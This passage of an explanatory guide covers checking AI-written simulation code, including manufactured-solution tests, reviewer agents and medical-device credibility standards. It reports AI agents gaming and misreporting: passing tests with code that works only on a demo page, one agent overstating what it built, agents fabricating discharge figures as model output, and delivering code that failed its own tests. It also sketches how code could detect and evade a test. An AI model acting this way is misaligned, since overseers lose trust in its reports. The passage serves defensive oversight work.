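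In seven of the eight unsuccessful tasks, the user would have known that they had not received an answer. The Judge was right to reject the three ill-posed problems, so those count in its favour.

The 1.5% figure is probably still a little low. It counts two failures, a buckling problem and a flow near a critical speed, and both seem to come from the 50 cases that Yang wrote. If so, the wrong answer among the 72 tasks would be a third failure, although the audit may have flagged it. The list of Yang's own cases also includes another failure that the audit missed. Counting these two additional failures would double the rate to 3%. One wrong answer in 72 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 7.5%. Leaving out the 12 design problems barely changes the rates, which become 42% and 1.6%.

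A bigger reason for caution is that Yang is the study's only author and founded the company developing the system, which Yang acknowledges is a significant conflict of interest. Three outside researchers repeated the work successfully, but only on the 12 design problems. The paper is also inconsistent about which language model the system used, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main text and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the supplement. The improvement is large enough that some of it is probably real, but a group with no stake in the product should repeat the test on new problems.

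### Errors that nobody can bound

The Judge is also supposed to give each answer a guaranteed limit on its error. Yang calls a problem *certifiable* if a program can calculate such a limit in finite time and show that it is within the user's tolerance. This requires more than approximating the solution, because a program may give a good answer without being able to show that it's good.

The limit comes from adding up the errors of each step in the calculation:

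total error ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + …

Here ε is the error a step introduces, and L is the most that the later steps can amplify it. The limit is useful only if every L is reasonably small.

Near a *bifurcation*, where one solution splits into several, L grows without limit. Suppose someone stands the steel bar from the previous section on end, clamps its foot to the floor and presses down on the top. If the bar is perfectly straight, it buckles at about 110,000 newtons. A real bar is always slightly bent, and the load bends it further:

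sideways deflection = initial deflection / (1 − load / buckling load)

At half the buckling load, an error of 0.1 mm in the initial shape becomes an error of 0.2 mm in the deflection. At 99% of the buckling load, it becomes 10 mm, so a user who needs the deflection to within 1 mm can't get a useful guarantee at that load.

Above the buckling load, a program that starts with a straight bar may wrongly return a straight bar. A perfectly straight bar still satisfies the equations at 120,000 newtons, although the slightest nudge would make it bend. The forces balance, the energy is correct and the solution is symmetrical, so an audit that tests for these things will pass it. The Judge examines only the load it is given, so it can't detect that the problem has another solution.

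Yang proposes three warnings for such cases but hasn't implemented them. The first solves the problem again with the parameters 5% higher and 5% lower, and raises an alarm if the answer changes by more than half. This wouldn't help here if the program returned a straight bar at all three loads. The second calculates whether small disturbances grow, and the third repeats the simulation five times with slightly different starting or boundary conditions. These two are more likely to expose the straight bar as an error, because a tiny sideways push should make it bend. An overseer can ask an agent to do the third without special software.

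### Laws that a finished run must obey

A reviewer can apply more specific tests if it knows what kind of system it is examining. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes six agents that set up, run and check phase-field simulations in MOOSE. The last agent, the Skeptic, tries to disprove each finished result by comparing it with conservation laws, limiting cases and scaling relations.

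Their main test concerned copper, which, like other metals, consists of many small crystals called grains. When the metal is hot, some grains grow by absorbing their neighbours, so the number of grains N falls. In two dimensions, theory predicts

1/N − 1/N₀ = k t

where N₀ is the initial number of grains, t is time and k is a constant at a given temperature. A plot of 1/N against time should therefore be a straight line, and the researchers required a line to explain at least 90% of the variation.

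The system wrote valid input files for all 25 tasks. In 19 of them, the simulation finished and the grains grew measurably, and 15 of those passed every physical test. A user could easily have accepted the other four results, because the simulation ran and the metal behaved roughly as expected. Manna and colleagues traced all the unsuccessful tasks to two defects in the system's input-file generator, so repairing those defects might fix most of the failures.

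Each law catches only certain mistakes. If the grain boundaries moved ten times too fast, k would be ten times too large, but the line would be just as straight. Comparing several temperatures adds another test, because k should follow

k ∝ exp(−Q / k_B T)

Q is the activation energy, which measures how strongly growth depends on temperature; k_B is Boltzmann's constant; and T is the absolute temperature. With a Q of 0.23 electronvolts, grains should grow about 2.4 times faster at 600 kelvin than at 500. A program that ignored temperature could pass the straight-line test in every run but fail this comparison between temperatures.

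Manna and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and, after correcting for their limited size, recovered a Q of 0.228 from an input of 0.230. This is good evidence that the simulations handle temperature correctly, but it doesn't show that 0.230 is the right value for copper. It also wouldn't reveal that the system had misread the user's value, unless the reviewer took Q from the original request rather than the input file.

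When the Skeptic rejects a run for a reason that looks fixable, the system changes the time step, the mesh or the length of the simulation and tries again, up to three times. Retrying is sensible, but each extra attempt gives a bad run another chance to pass by luck. The system logs its corrections, and an overseer should read them.

### Looking at pictures of the flow

An experienced engineer can often spot a bad simulation by looking at it. AI CFD Scientist, the system described earlier whose mesh gate was too lenient, tries to automate this with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. One agent decides what to plot and another writes the plotting script. The vision-language model first checks that the plots are readable, then checks them for the flow features that the task should produce.

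The check found a mistake when the system compared turbulence models for flow over a step. The flow leaves the wall at the step and rejoins it further downstream, so the distance between the two points should be positive. The system's script gave a small negative distance for all four models, and the values for three of them were identical. The solver had finished normally, so its log showed no sign of the mistake.

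Somasekharan and colleagues tested the check more systematically by damaging simulations that had already passed it. They took four simulations (a jet, a step, a series of hills and a channel) and planted four faults in each, one at a time:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Deleted some of the output | 4 of 4 |
| Changed the request to ask for a value the flow couldn't reach | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced data with zeros | 4 of 4 |
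| Cut the run short | 2 of 4 |

The check caught 14 of the 16 faults. It missed a jet simulation that stopped at a time of 0.5 instead of 8 and a channel flow simulation that stopped at 500 instead of 5,000. In both cases the researchers had also changed the end time in the settings, so the pictures appeared to show a finished run. They suggest first using a fixed rule to test whether the results have levelled off, then passing them to the vision-language model.

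But the check also flagged all four undamaged simulations. It approved only two of the 20 cases, and both had faults. A reviewer that rejected everything would have caught all 16 faults with the same number of false alarms. Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the test, because the requests mentioned outputs that its small set of pictures didn't include. That's plausible, but missing pictures could also explain some of the 14 catches, since the researchers counted any call for a revision or rerun as a catch, whatever the reason.

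The faults were also easier to detect than many real ones. A short script could find deleted files and zeros, and none of the faults gave the simulation the wrong boundary condition or viscosity. The system's own earlier projects may be a better guide, and there the check caught 7 of 21 silent failures. That is useful for a check that takes little more than a minute per simulation, but the other two thirds of the failures have to be found some other way.

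### Recalculating the reported numbers

A sound simulation can still lead to a wrong report if the agent reads the wrong file or averages over the wrong period. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulations of wind around buildings. It calls a result *usable* if an independent program can recalculate the reported numbers from the raw output.

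Planners often compare several such simulations, and the comparison is fair only if everything except the condition being compared stays the same. In one task, for example, three simulations must differ only in the roughness of the ground. Each task has a contract that specifies what may change, what must stay fixed and which files the agent must deliver. A result can become unusable if the agent leaves out the sample times, includes a file from an earlier run or changes a condition that should have stayed fixed.

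The researchers gave up to 60 points for complete files and records, and up to 40 for numbers that the scorer could recalculate and compare with a reference. On 30 OpenFOAM tasks, an ordinary agent scored at least 60 points 28 times but earned credit for its numbers only six times. In at least 22 tasks, then, the agent earned full marks for its files and records but none for its numbers.

Qu and colleagues then added WindPilot, a program that controls how the agent works. It records which run produced each file, applies fixed checks against the contract, and only then has a language model review the result. With WindPilot, the agent earned credit for its numbers on 17 tasks, up from 6, and full marks on 3, up from 0. It also needed fewer steps, 105 on average instead of 130, perhaps because it found its mistakes before building on them.

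These are clear gains, although the same researchers designed the tasks and WindPilot, and 13 tasks still earned no points for their numbers. Recalculation can show that a wind speed came from the simulation, but the simulation could still have the wrong inflow.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Reviewers that read code can in principle find mistakes that don't show in its output. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, tested how well language models do this. They collected 32 solvers for heat, waves and fluid flow, and made a faulty copy of each that still ran, by reversing a sign, adding a term or disabling a step. An agent judged whether each program was physically valid, first after reading it and again after up to six actions, such as running it or analysing its output.

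Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93% of the programs correctly just by reading them, when it used its more thorough reasoning setting. Running them added only about two percentage points. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash gained up to nine points from running the programs, but it often didn't understand what it had found. When it correctly called a program invalid, 31% of its explanations missed every planted defect and 21% made a false claim about the code. Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one of the faulty lines. (Another language model graded these explanations, so the percentages are approximate.)

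The cause of a failure matters because somebody has to repair the program. Suppose the rod program subtracts the diffusion term instead of adding it. Heat flows from cold to hot, and the temperatures explode, much as they do when the time step is too long. A reviewer that blames the time step is right to reject the program, but a shorter step won't fix it. If the author then caps the temperature at 100 °C, the explosion disappears even though the sign is still wrong. An overseer should therefore ask the reviewer to name the faulty line and show that correcting it solves the problem.

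False alarms matter too. In a second test, eight open-weight language models compared a program with its equations, a description and its output. They reported a disagreement in 63% of the cases with a faulty program, but also in 47% of the cases where everything agreed. If 30 of 100 AI-written programs were wrong, a reviewer with these rates would approve about 48, of which 11 would be wrong. That is 23%, hardly better than the 30% before review. A reviewer that judged 93% of both good and bad programs correctly would approve about 67, of which only two would be wrong. The solvers in these tests were short textbook examples, so even a good reviewer will probably do worse on a large program.

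### Fixed rules, model judgement and shared mistakes

Fixed rules give the same verdict every time, and anyone can read them to see what a pass means. They work well for errors that can be checked numerically, such as mismatched units, an unstable time step or a result that is still drifting, but they catch only errors that someone anticipated. A language model can notice others, such as a flow that rejoins the wall upstream of the step it has left. However, its approval is weaker evidence than a pass from the rules, because it can overlook a run that stopped after a tenth of the intended time. It therefore makes sense to apply the rules first, as WindPilot does, and use the language model for what they can't cover.

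Even combined, these checks can miss a program that simulates the wrong problem. In the rod example, the user asked for an end kept at 20 °C, but the program insulated it. The program could still pass every test. Its units match, the problem is well-posed, and the program conserves heat and keeps every temperature between 20 °C and 100 °C. Doubling the rod's length would quadruple its warm-up time, as theory predicts. The plot is a smooth curve, and recalculating the time from the raw output gives 386 seconds again.

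Only a comparison with the user's request can reveal this mistake, but the reviewers mostly work from another agent's version of the request. The Judge checks a specification that a language model wrote, AutoMOOSE's agents all share one plan, and AI CFD Scientist compares its pictures with a requirement from another of its agents. If the first agent misreads the request, the reviewer checks against the same misreading. The MOOSE verifier has this problem too when a language model writes its contract. Yang found wrong equations in 4 of 20 specifications written from deliberately vague requests, and reports in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it catches 75%. The Judge found these errors through inconsistent units and impossible values, and an insulated end has neither.

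The contracts in the urban-wind study avoid this problem because they are part of the task and don't depend on how the agent interprets it, but somebody has to write them.

Comments in the code can also mislead the reviewer. Berman and colleagues replaced the comments in some programs with comments from a different type of solver. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, then accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. Gemini 3.7 Flash did much better. An agent that misreads a request will probably write comments that match its misreading, such as "insulated far end, as requested", and a reviewer that trusts them won't check further.

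A simple precaution is to give the reviewer the user's original words and the code without its comments, and to withhold the author's specification until the reviewer has written its own list of equations and conditions to compare with it. The two language models may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, but the reviewer won't have copied the author's mistake.

Before relying on any reviewer, an overseer should test it on a few programs with known faults and about as many without. AI CFD Scientist's image check would have looked like a clear success if its developers had tested it on only the 16 damaged simulations.

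## Who writes and holds the tests

Roache wrote in 1998 that once convergence tests have shown a code to be second-order accurate, "it would take some strange coding to nullify this test". He therefore considered reading the source code neither necessary nor sufficient for verification. He also thought it ridiculous to expect programmers not to verify their own code, and he was willing to trust their results if they presented them in full, because "fraud is not usually the issue".

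Both views assume that the author isn't writing code just to pass the test. That is reasonable for a physicist who writes a heat solver for their own research, since they gain nothing from a wrong solver that passes. The assumption is less safe for an AI agent, because developers often train language models by rewarding code that passes tests, and users often tell agents to keep going until the tests pass. Either practice can favour code that passes over code that is right, even if nobody intends it.

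### What strange coding could look like

The manufactured test of the steady rod had the source π² sin(πx) and the solution sin(πx). A program that ignored heat conduction and divided the source by π² would pass it with no error on any grid. The lack of any error would be a warning, since a correct program is off by 0.0083 with ten cells. But one more line of code would add a fake error that shrinks at the right rate.

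If testers build the manufactured solution from sines, it is easy to guess, because sines often reappear in the source term. Testers also have to give the program boundary values, and starting values if the problem depends on time, all taken directly from the manufactured solution.

The function u = eˣ sin(2x) is harder to recognise. Its source is

f = −u″ = eˣ (3 sin 2x − 4 cos 2x)

which isn't a multiple of u. With this source, the program that divides by π² gives 0.06 in the middle of the rod, where the right answer is 1.39. However, an agent that saw the formula while writing the program could still recover u by integrating twice with symbolic algebra.

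The time at which the tester chooses the function therefore matters more than how well the source term disguises it. If the tester chooses it after the agent has finished, the program has to compute the right solution from whatever source term and boundary values it receives, which is what a solver does.

Roache allowed one exception to his remark, a limit in the code that the convergence test never reaches. Suppose an agent capped a rod's temperatures at 100 °C to stop them from growing without bound, then fixed the underlying mistake but left the cap in place. A manufactured solution with values between 0 and 1 would never reach the cap, so the program would pass the test but give wrong answers for a rod heated to 600 °C. Scaling the manufactured solution to the temperatures of the real problem would expose the cap.

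### Error, optimisation pressure and gaming

When a wrong program passes a test, the simplest explanation is *ordinary error*. In an earlier example, a formula for the heat flow at the end of a rod was only first-order accurate but looked second-order when the manufactured solution was sin(πx). Whoever wrote the formula could have run the test in good faith and believed the result.

*Optimisation pressure* arises when somebody keeps changing a program until it passes a test. Suppose 5% of faulty versions would pass by luck. If an agent tries 20 faulty versions, and their chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Training on test results can have a similar effect over many more attempts.

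*Deliberate gaming* means that the author knows the program is wrong and writes it to pass the tests anyway. Passing the tests can't establish intent, because ordinary error and optimisation pressure can also produce a wrong program that passes. An AI agent's written reasoning may help, but it doesn't always reliably explain why the agent did something.

An overseer can usually choose a defence without settling the question. In the example above, a new test the agent has never seen would still let through only 5% of faulty programs, however many versions the agent had tried. The explanation matters more afterwards, because an ordinary mistake needs a repair, but if an agent knowingly delivered a false result, the overseer should also doubt its logs and its other reports.

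### Agents that can run the tests

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied how coding agents behave when they can run the tests during development. The agents built web software, not a simulation. They had to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programmers could reuse, and 222 tests checked the table's behaviour on a demonstration page.

GitHub's Copilot made 18 attempts, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six attempts, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

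Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. With access, the agents used the tests in 11 of the 12 attempts, and each of those 11 programs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 11, at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, worked only on the demonstration page. The library's own version was missing or never used. One agent reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing, but it had put everything into a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

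The instructions asked for reusable parts in every attempt. In two of the seven cases, they also described the tests as a development aid, not the goal. Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents couldn't read the code behind them. They studied only one task and two agents, and leave open how common the behaviour is. Still, their results suggest that hiding a test's code isn't enough if the agent can run the test repeatedly.

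The same could easily happen with a simulation. If a user asks for a general heat solver and every visible test uses a half-metre rod, an agent could hard-code that length and still pass.

Ma and colleagues confirmed their findings by disabling parts of the libraries. One table still passed all 29 resizing tests after they switched off its library's resizing code. Another table, which did use its library, failed 12 of the 29 after the same change. An overseer can try this with a solver by switching off the diffusion term and repeating the manufactured test. If the program still passes, the test isn't checking that term.

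Agents also deliver programs that have failed tests the agents ran themselves. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines 300 coding requests that agents failed. In at least 43 of them, the agent had run a test it would later fail in the final grading, and the last result it saw for that test was also a failure. This resembles the agents that calculated a poor fit to their data and delivered the model anyway. An overseer could find such failures without a hidden test by reading the output of the agent's last test run.

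### Results with no simulation behind them

In *KISS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit of tested scripts, protocols and troubleshooting advice to help agents run Earth-science models. In the main experiment, ten agents made 3,000 attempts to simulate river flow at three stations in China's Huai River basin. With the toolkit, the best agents succeeded in 84% of their attempts.

In a separate, much smaller experiment without the toolkit, six agents had ten attempts each at one station and had to write all the processing scripts themselves within an hour. Kimi Coding and Qwen3 Coder+ made up figures for the river's discharge (the volume of water that flows past each second) and presented them as the model's output.

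Other agents' failures were easier to see. GPT-5.3 Codex completed runs that scored −0.6, −1.0 and −68.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. Claude Opus succeeded in four of its ten attempts and Claude Sonnet in one. Li and colleagues describe these agents as stuck on the same error for the whole session.

Invented discharge is more serious because it looks like success. The user receives discharge values that no model simulated, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone. It may not have meant to, because programmers often use made-up data as a placeholder while they test a script, and an agent could do the same and lose track of it.

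Comparing the discharge with measurements may not reveal the problem. The agents' working environment in the main experiment included the measured discharge, so an agent could have copied it and earned a perfect score. Li and colleagues give 0.2 as the minimum score for success in their main account, but their own standard set-up scored 0.148 at one station. If a correct run can fail the test, an agent that keeps trying can pass only by doing something else.

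A better defence is to check where the results came from. After their validation runs, Li and colleagues checked the log files to confirm that the model had run and that the reported scores matched. They also divided the work among four agents for toolkits that agents had built without supervision. One ran the model, one fetched the measurements in a separate session, one recalculated the scores from the raw files, and one approved or rejected the result.

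Rerunning the model is safer than relying on a log, because an agent that can fabricate a discharge file can also fabricate a log. The river model takes only 5 to 20 minutes to run.

#### Fields copied from another grid

*OSWorld-Science* (2026) is a benchmark of 146 tasks in scientific software, including the simulation packages OpenFOAM and ANSYS. Its scoring programs check only the files and the software's state at the end of an attempt. This lets agents choose their own method, but a finished file doesn't always show how the agent produced it.

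Suppose a user asks for a grid study of the steady rod. The agent runs the program with 10 cells, then interpolates the result onto grids of 20 and 40 cells. The temperature at the middle of the rod is 1.0083 on all three grids, so the grid convergence index is zero and the result appears to have no discretization error. Actually running the program with 40 cells would give 1.0005.

This could be an innocent mistake. Solvers often start from an interpolated coarse solution to save time, and a solver with a loose stopping rule might then stop immediately.

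The overseer can detect the copy by substituting the temperatures into the discretised equation. Halfway between two of the original grid points, linear interpolation makes uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁ exactly zero. The equation includes a heat source there, so the residual is as large as the source. This check takes much less computation than solving the equation again.

#### Agents that test their own tools

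*El Agente Forjador* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write their own tools for quantum simulations. One agent writes a tool and its tests, and revises the tool until all the tests pass. A second agent reviews the tool. Another agent evaluates the final report and is instructed to look through the working files to prevent cheating.

Zhang and colleagues still list "reward exploitation" as a limitation, meaning that agents may learn to exploit weaknesses in the evaluation. They describe this as a risk but didn't measure how often it happens. As an example of a hidden mistake, they give a search for a molecule's most stable shape that stops at a saddle point, where some change in shape could still lower the energy. They suggest checks based on conservation laws, symmetries and known limits, which are harder to exploit, although a simulation based on a misread request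 can still pass them.

The agents' own tests did help. In a simulation of a rubidium atom, an agent compared its result with an exact solution, found that it had confused the atom's two states, and corrected the mistake. This supports Roache's view that authors should test their own code.

But agents could also edit a tool during a task without rerunning its original tests. When the system started with no tools, agents based on Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edited or created tool files in more than 40% of iterations.

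### How well language models write tests

An overseer could ask a second language model to write the tests. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this might work by giving ten language models 33 tasks at the level of a first graduate course in computational mechanics. For each task, each model wrote a function and, in a separate request, tests for that function. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the researchers' correct function and rejected every faulty version they had prepared.

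Gemini 3 Pro wrote correct code for 30 tasks in at least one of five attempts, and for 26 tasks in all five. GPT-5 wrote the best tests, with an average success rate of 73.8%. On the hardest tasks, which concerned buckling, every language model's tests had a success rate close to zero, even where some models had written correct code. These language models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably do better, but the results are a good reason not to assume that writing a test is easier than writing the program.

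In one task, for example, a function calculates the stiffness of a beam, and a faulty version swaps the second moments of area for the two bending directions. This is the same mistake as swapping the width and depth of the steel bar. A test that used a square bar would miss it, because the two second moments would be equal. A good tester has to imagine what could be wrong with the program, as well as know the right answer.

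The score of 73.8% may overstate how well the language models write tests, because Mohammadzadeh and colleagues told them which tests to write and what each should check. Some of the faulty functions were also easy to reject, such as one that returned random numbers. An overseer can still use the scoring method by planting a few mistakes in a solver and counting how many the tests catch.

### Dividing the work

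The agent can write the solver and as many tests as it likes, but the overseer should control the test that decides whether to accept it. For a program that solves differential equations, the work could go like this:

1. The overseer writes down the equations, boundary conditions and parameter values. They ask for a program that takes the source term, boundary values, starting values and grid as inputs.
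2. The agent writes the program and tests it.
3. The overseer saves a copy that the agent can't change.
4. The overseer chooses a manufactured solution and at least three grids.
5. The overseer derives the source term from the equations in step 1, or has someone else derive it and checks the result.
6. The overseer runs the saved copy without the agent and calculates the errors and the observed order from the output.
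7. If the program passes, the overseer uses the same copy for the real problem.

The order of the steps matters because a test the agent has seen can influence the program. *PDEAgent-Bench* hides its reference solutions for much the same reason. If the program fails, the overseer should tell the agent what went wrong, then choose a different function to test the next version. The old function can remain as an ordinary visible test.

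The fifth step needs care, since a wrong source would make a correct program fail. A quick check is to calculate the source at one point in two ways. For u = eˣ sin(2x), the formula gives f = 0.60 at x = 0.5. The finite difference −(uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁)/h², using u at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, also gives 0.60. This takes a minute in a spreadsheet and would catch a wrong sign or a missing factor.

A second agent could do steps 4 to 6, as long as it works from the approved equations and can't share files with the first. The overseer would then only have to approve the equations, check the source at a few points and look at the errors.

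These steps wouldn't stop a program that detects a test and switches to different code. For example, the heated rod in the user's problem has no heat source, so a program could treat any non-zero source as a sign of a test. One defence is to add a tiny source to the user's problem. The answer should change only slightly, and a large change would suggest that the program uses different code for the two cases. Reading the code is also more useful here than Roache allowed, because the overseer can search it for checks on whether the source is zero.

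### What checking costs

A manufactured test takes little work to create because differentiating a known function is much easier than solving an equation. The work depends on the equations rather than the length of the program, so the 1,800-line, dense program that Roache and his colleagues verified needed no more algebra than a short program for the same equations would have.

The test can also use small grids. Three-dimensional grids 10, 20 and 40 cells across have 73,000 cells in total, less than 1% of the number in a ten-million-cell simulation.

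There are few measurements of how long overseers spend on these checks, so the comparisons in this table are rough judgements:

| Check | What the overseer does | Effort compared with writing the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the program | Starts the saved copy | Very small, but a long simulation needs its full computing time again |
| Withheld manufactured solution | Chooses a function, derives the source and runs several grids | Small for a long solver, about equal for the one-line rod formula |
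| Switch off a term | Changes a line and repeats the test | Small if the term is easy to find |
| Grid study of the real problem | Starts runs on finer grids | Little attention, but at least eight times the computing for each halving in three dimensions |
| Compare the equations with the request | Reads the specification or the code | Small for a short specification, possibly as much as rewriting for a long solver |
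| Compare with new measurements | Arranges an experiment | Often much greater |

Frochte and Schmidt found a similar divide in their study of machine models. Their checks on the delivered files needed only a few simulations, but an expert had to spend time reading a model to judge whether somebody could reuse it.

AI systems write code so quickly that testing it seems slow by comparison. If a person spends a month writing a solver, a day of testing adds about 5% to the work. If an agent writes the same solver in ten minutes, that day is nearly all of the work, and a busy user will be tempted to skip it. It is fairer to compare the day of testing with the month it would have taken to write the solver by hand.

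Having AI write a very simple solver may not save time. Someone who can derive the source for the heated rod and interpret the convergence test could probably write the rod program just as quickly.

Checking also takes a lot of work when there are no equations to differentiate. A factory simulation has no source term, so an overseer can't make up an answer and work backwards. They can work out simple cases by hand, such as a single machine with a steady supply of parts, but these may not test the rules for breaks, priorities and shared workers. Testing all those rules together usually requires a second model of the factory, which takes about as much work to build as the first.

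## How much evidence a decision requires

Checking takes time, and there is always another check to run, so an overseer has to decide when to stop. Engineers base that decision on how the result will be used. ASME takes this approach in VVUQ 40, its standard for medical devices, published in 2018 as V&V 40. A model needs more *credibility* (trust in its predictions, based on all the available evidence) when a decision relies on it heavily and when a wrong decision would do serious harm.

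### From the question to the goals

VVUQ 40 starts with the decision and works towards the checks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the steps in the webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), using a metal implant that might crack under repeated loading:

1. State the *question of interest*. It should be about the real world, not the model. "Is the implant safe?" is too broad, but "Will the implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial load we expect?" is precise enough.
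2. State the *context of use*, which is the model's role in answering the question. For the implant, engineers combine the simulation with fatigue tests on real specimens to estimate a safety factor.
3. Assess the *model risk*, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. It combines *model influence* (how much the decision depends on the simulation rather than other evidence) with *decision consequence* (the harm a wrong decision could cause, and how likely that harm is).
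4. Set a *credibility goal* for each factor that makes the evidence stronger or weaker. One factor is the number of specimens in the validation experiment. The options, from least to most rigorous, are a single specimen, several, or enough for proper statistics. A medium model risk would justify several.
5. Do the work, then judge whether the evidence is adequate for the context of use.

Setting goals before the work starts matters because an agent can deliver a neat convergence plot within minutes, and an overseer who has set no goals may then decide that the plot is all the evidence they need.

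Model influence can be higher than it looks, even when a physical test follows the simulation. A worked example from ASME (2026) concerns the tibial tray, the metal plate that sits on the shinbone in an artificial knee. A simulation identifies the worst-case tray size, which then goes through a physical fatigue test. If the simulation picks the wrong size, the tested tray may pass while the weakest size goes untested.

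### How the FDA uses the standard

The FDA's 2023 guidance of the same name builds on VVUQ 40 and is for companies that submit simulations as evidence about a device. Pras Pathmanathan, the FDA scientist who gave the webinar, explained that VVUQ 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will validate a model with new, well-controlled bench tests. That works for a model of how much an implant heats up in an MRI scanner, but less well for a model of a whole population of patients.

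The guidance therefore sorts evidence into eight categories, without ranking them. They include code verification, calibration, bench tests, tests in animals or patients, and comparisons between a group of virtual patients and a real population. The FDA recommends that every submission include some evidence about the code, some about numerical error and some about agreement with the real world.

The FDA doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, because that depends on the case. It recommends that, before doing the work, a company explain why its planned evidence would be adequate and ask the agency for comments. A company that misses some of its goals can still argue that the results are sufficient. This could become a loophole, but reviewers can at least compare the argument with the original plan.

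### One simulation, two decisions

Suppose a company is designing a drug pump that patients wear against their skin. An AI agent writes a program that calculates the temperature of the pump's skin side:

skin-side temperature = room temperature + R × power

R is the thermal resistance, in degrees per watt, which the program calculates from the housing's shape and materials. The company first uses the program to choose three of twenty housings to build. Later, somebody wants to use the program to set the pump's maximum power so that the skin side stays below 43 °C in a 35 °C room.

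Suppose the program assumes that air moves freely around the pump, but patients wear it under clothing, which makes the real R 25% higher for every housing. The program calculates R as 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8 for the best three housings, while the real values are 5.0, 5.5 and 6.0. The ranking is still correct, but the program allows 8 / 4.0 = 2 watts for the best housing, and at that power the real pump would reach 35 + 5.0 × 2 = 45 °C.

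The same mistake is harmless in the first use and dangerous in the second, so the two uses need different evidence:

| | Choosing prototypes | Setting the power limit |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which three housings should we build? | What is the highest power that keeps the skin side below 43 °C in a 35 °C room? |
| Context of use | The program ranks the housings, and the company then measures the prototypes | The program sets the limit, with no measurements in a room that hot |
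| Model influence | High | High |
| Decision consequence | A wasted prototype or a missed design | A burn |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Intent fidelity | The overseer reads the specification | A second person also compares every condition and material value in the program with the request |
| Code verification | One case that the overseer can solve by hand | A withheld manufactured solution for every type of boundary condition in use |
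| Solution verification | The same cell size for every housing, and a finer mesh for the top few | Three meshes, with an allowance for the remaining error |
| Validation | None beforehand | Measurements of finished pumps under clothing, at several powers and in a room close to 35 °C |
| Uncertainty | A few runs to see whether the ranking changes | Ranges for clothing, power and materials, each with a source |
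| Reproduction | The overseer keeps a copy of the program | Someone other than the agent reruns that copy |

(The FDA lets companies define their own credibility factors, so an overseer can include intent fidelity as one of them.)

Choosing prototypes still requires some checking, because a mistake may affect only some designs. If the agent gave the aluminium housings the conductivity of plastic, those designs would rank too low and nobody would build them. Measuring the three chosen prototypes wouldn't reveal the mistake. Building and measuring one low-ranked aluminium housing as well would be a cheap way to detect it.

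For the power limit, suppose measurements under clothing correct R to 5.0, with a standard uncertainty of 6%. Allowing for twice that uncertainty raises R to 5.6 and gives a limit of 1.43 watts. Extra work that halved the uncertainty would raise the limit to 1.51 watts. If the pump needs only 1.2 watts, that work can't change the decision, so the checking can stop. If it needs 1.5 watts, the work may be worth doing. This reasoning applies only once the program has passed verification, because the 6% doesn't allow for coding mistakes.

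The company could also reduce the model's influence instead of increasing its credibility. Measuring a covered pump in a 35 °C room is easy, and the decision would then depend much less on the simulation. That option isn't available for a nuclear containment building.

The biggest danger is probably that nobody will notice the change of use, because the program is the same, it seemed to work before, and its author is no longer around to say they wrote it only for ranking. An overseer should go back to the first step whenever the question changes.

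### Maturity scores

Other organisations grade the evidence on a scale. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed a method at Sandia that scores six elements from 0 to 3. The elements are geometric detail, the physics and material models, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification with sensitivity analysis. Here is a condensed version of the levels for two of them:

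| Level | Code verification | Solution verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judgement only | Numerical errors are unknown or large |
| 1 | The team follows software-quality procedures, runs routine tests and makes some benchmark comparisons | The team estimates numerical errors qualitatively and checks its own inputs and outputs |
| 2 | Testers measure the order of accuracy of some algorithms | Estimates show small errors in some results, and someone independent checks the inputs and outputs |
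| 3 | Testers measure the order of all important algorithms, and independent reviewers examine the work | Errors are small in all important results, and someone independent reproduces the important simulations |

A project separately decides which level it requires for each element, then looks for elements that fall short. Oberkampf and colleagues advise against averaging the scores, which they compare to judging a chain's strength by the average strength of its links. If managers insist on a summary, they should also see the lowest and highest scores.

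The scores for validation and uncertainty can be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. This seems too lenient, because a team that knows nothing about its numerical error can still score 2 for validation, even though its agreement with experiment may be accidental, as it was for the four-cell rod.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) covers every kind of model the agency uses. NASA first developed it in response to reports that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version has two assessments. The first grades the model itself on five factors: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and how its development was managed. The second grades a particular set of results on six factors, including the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty and whether the proposed use suits the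 model. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the grades run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4.

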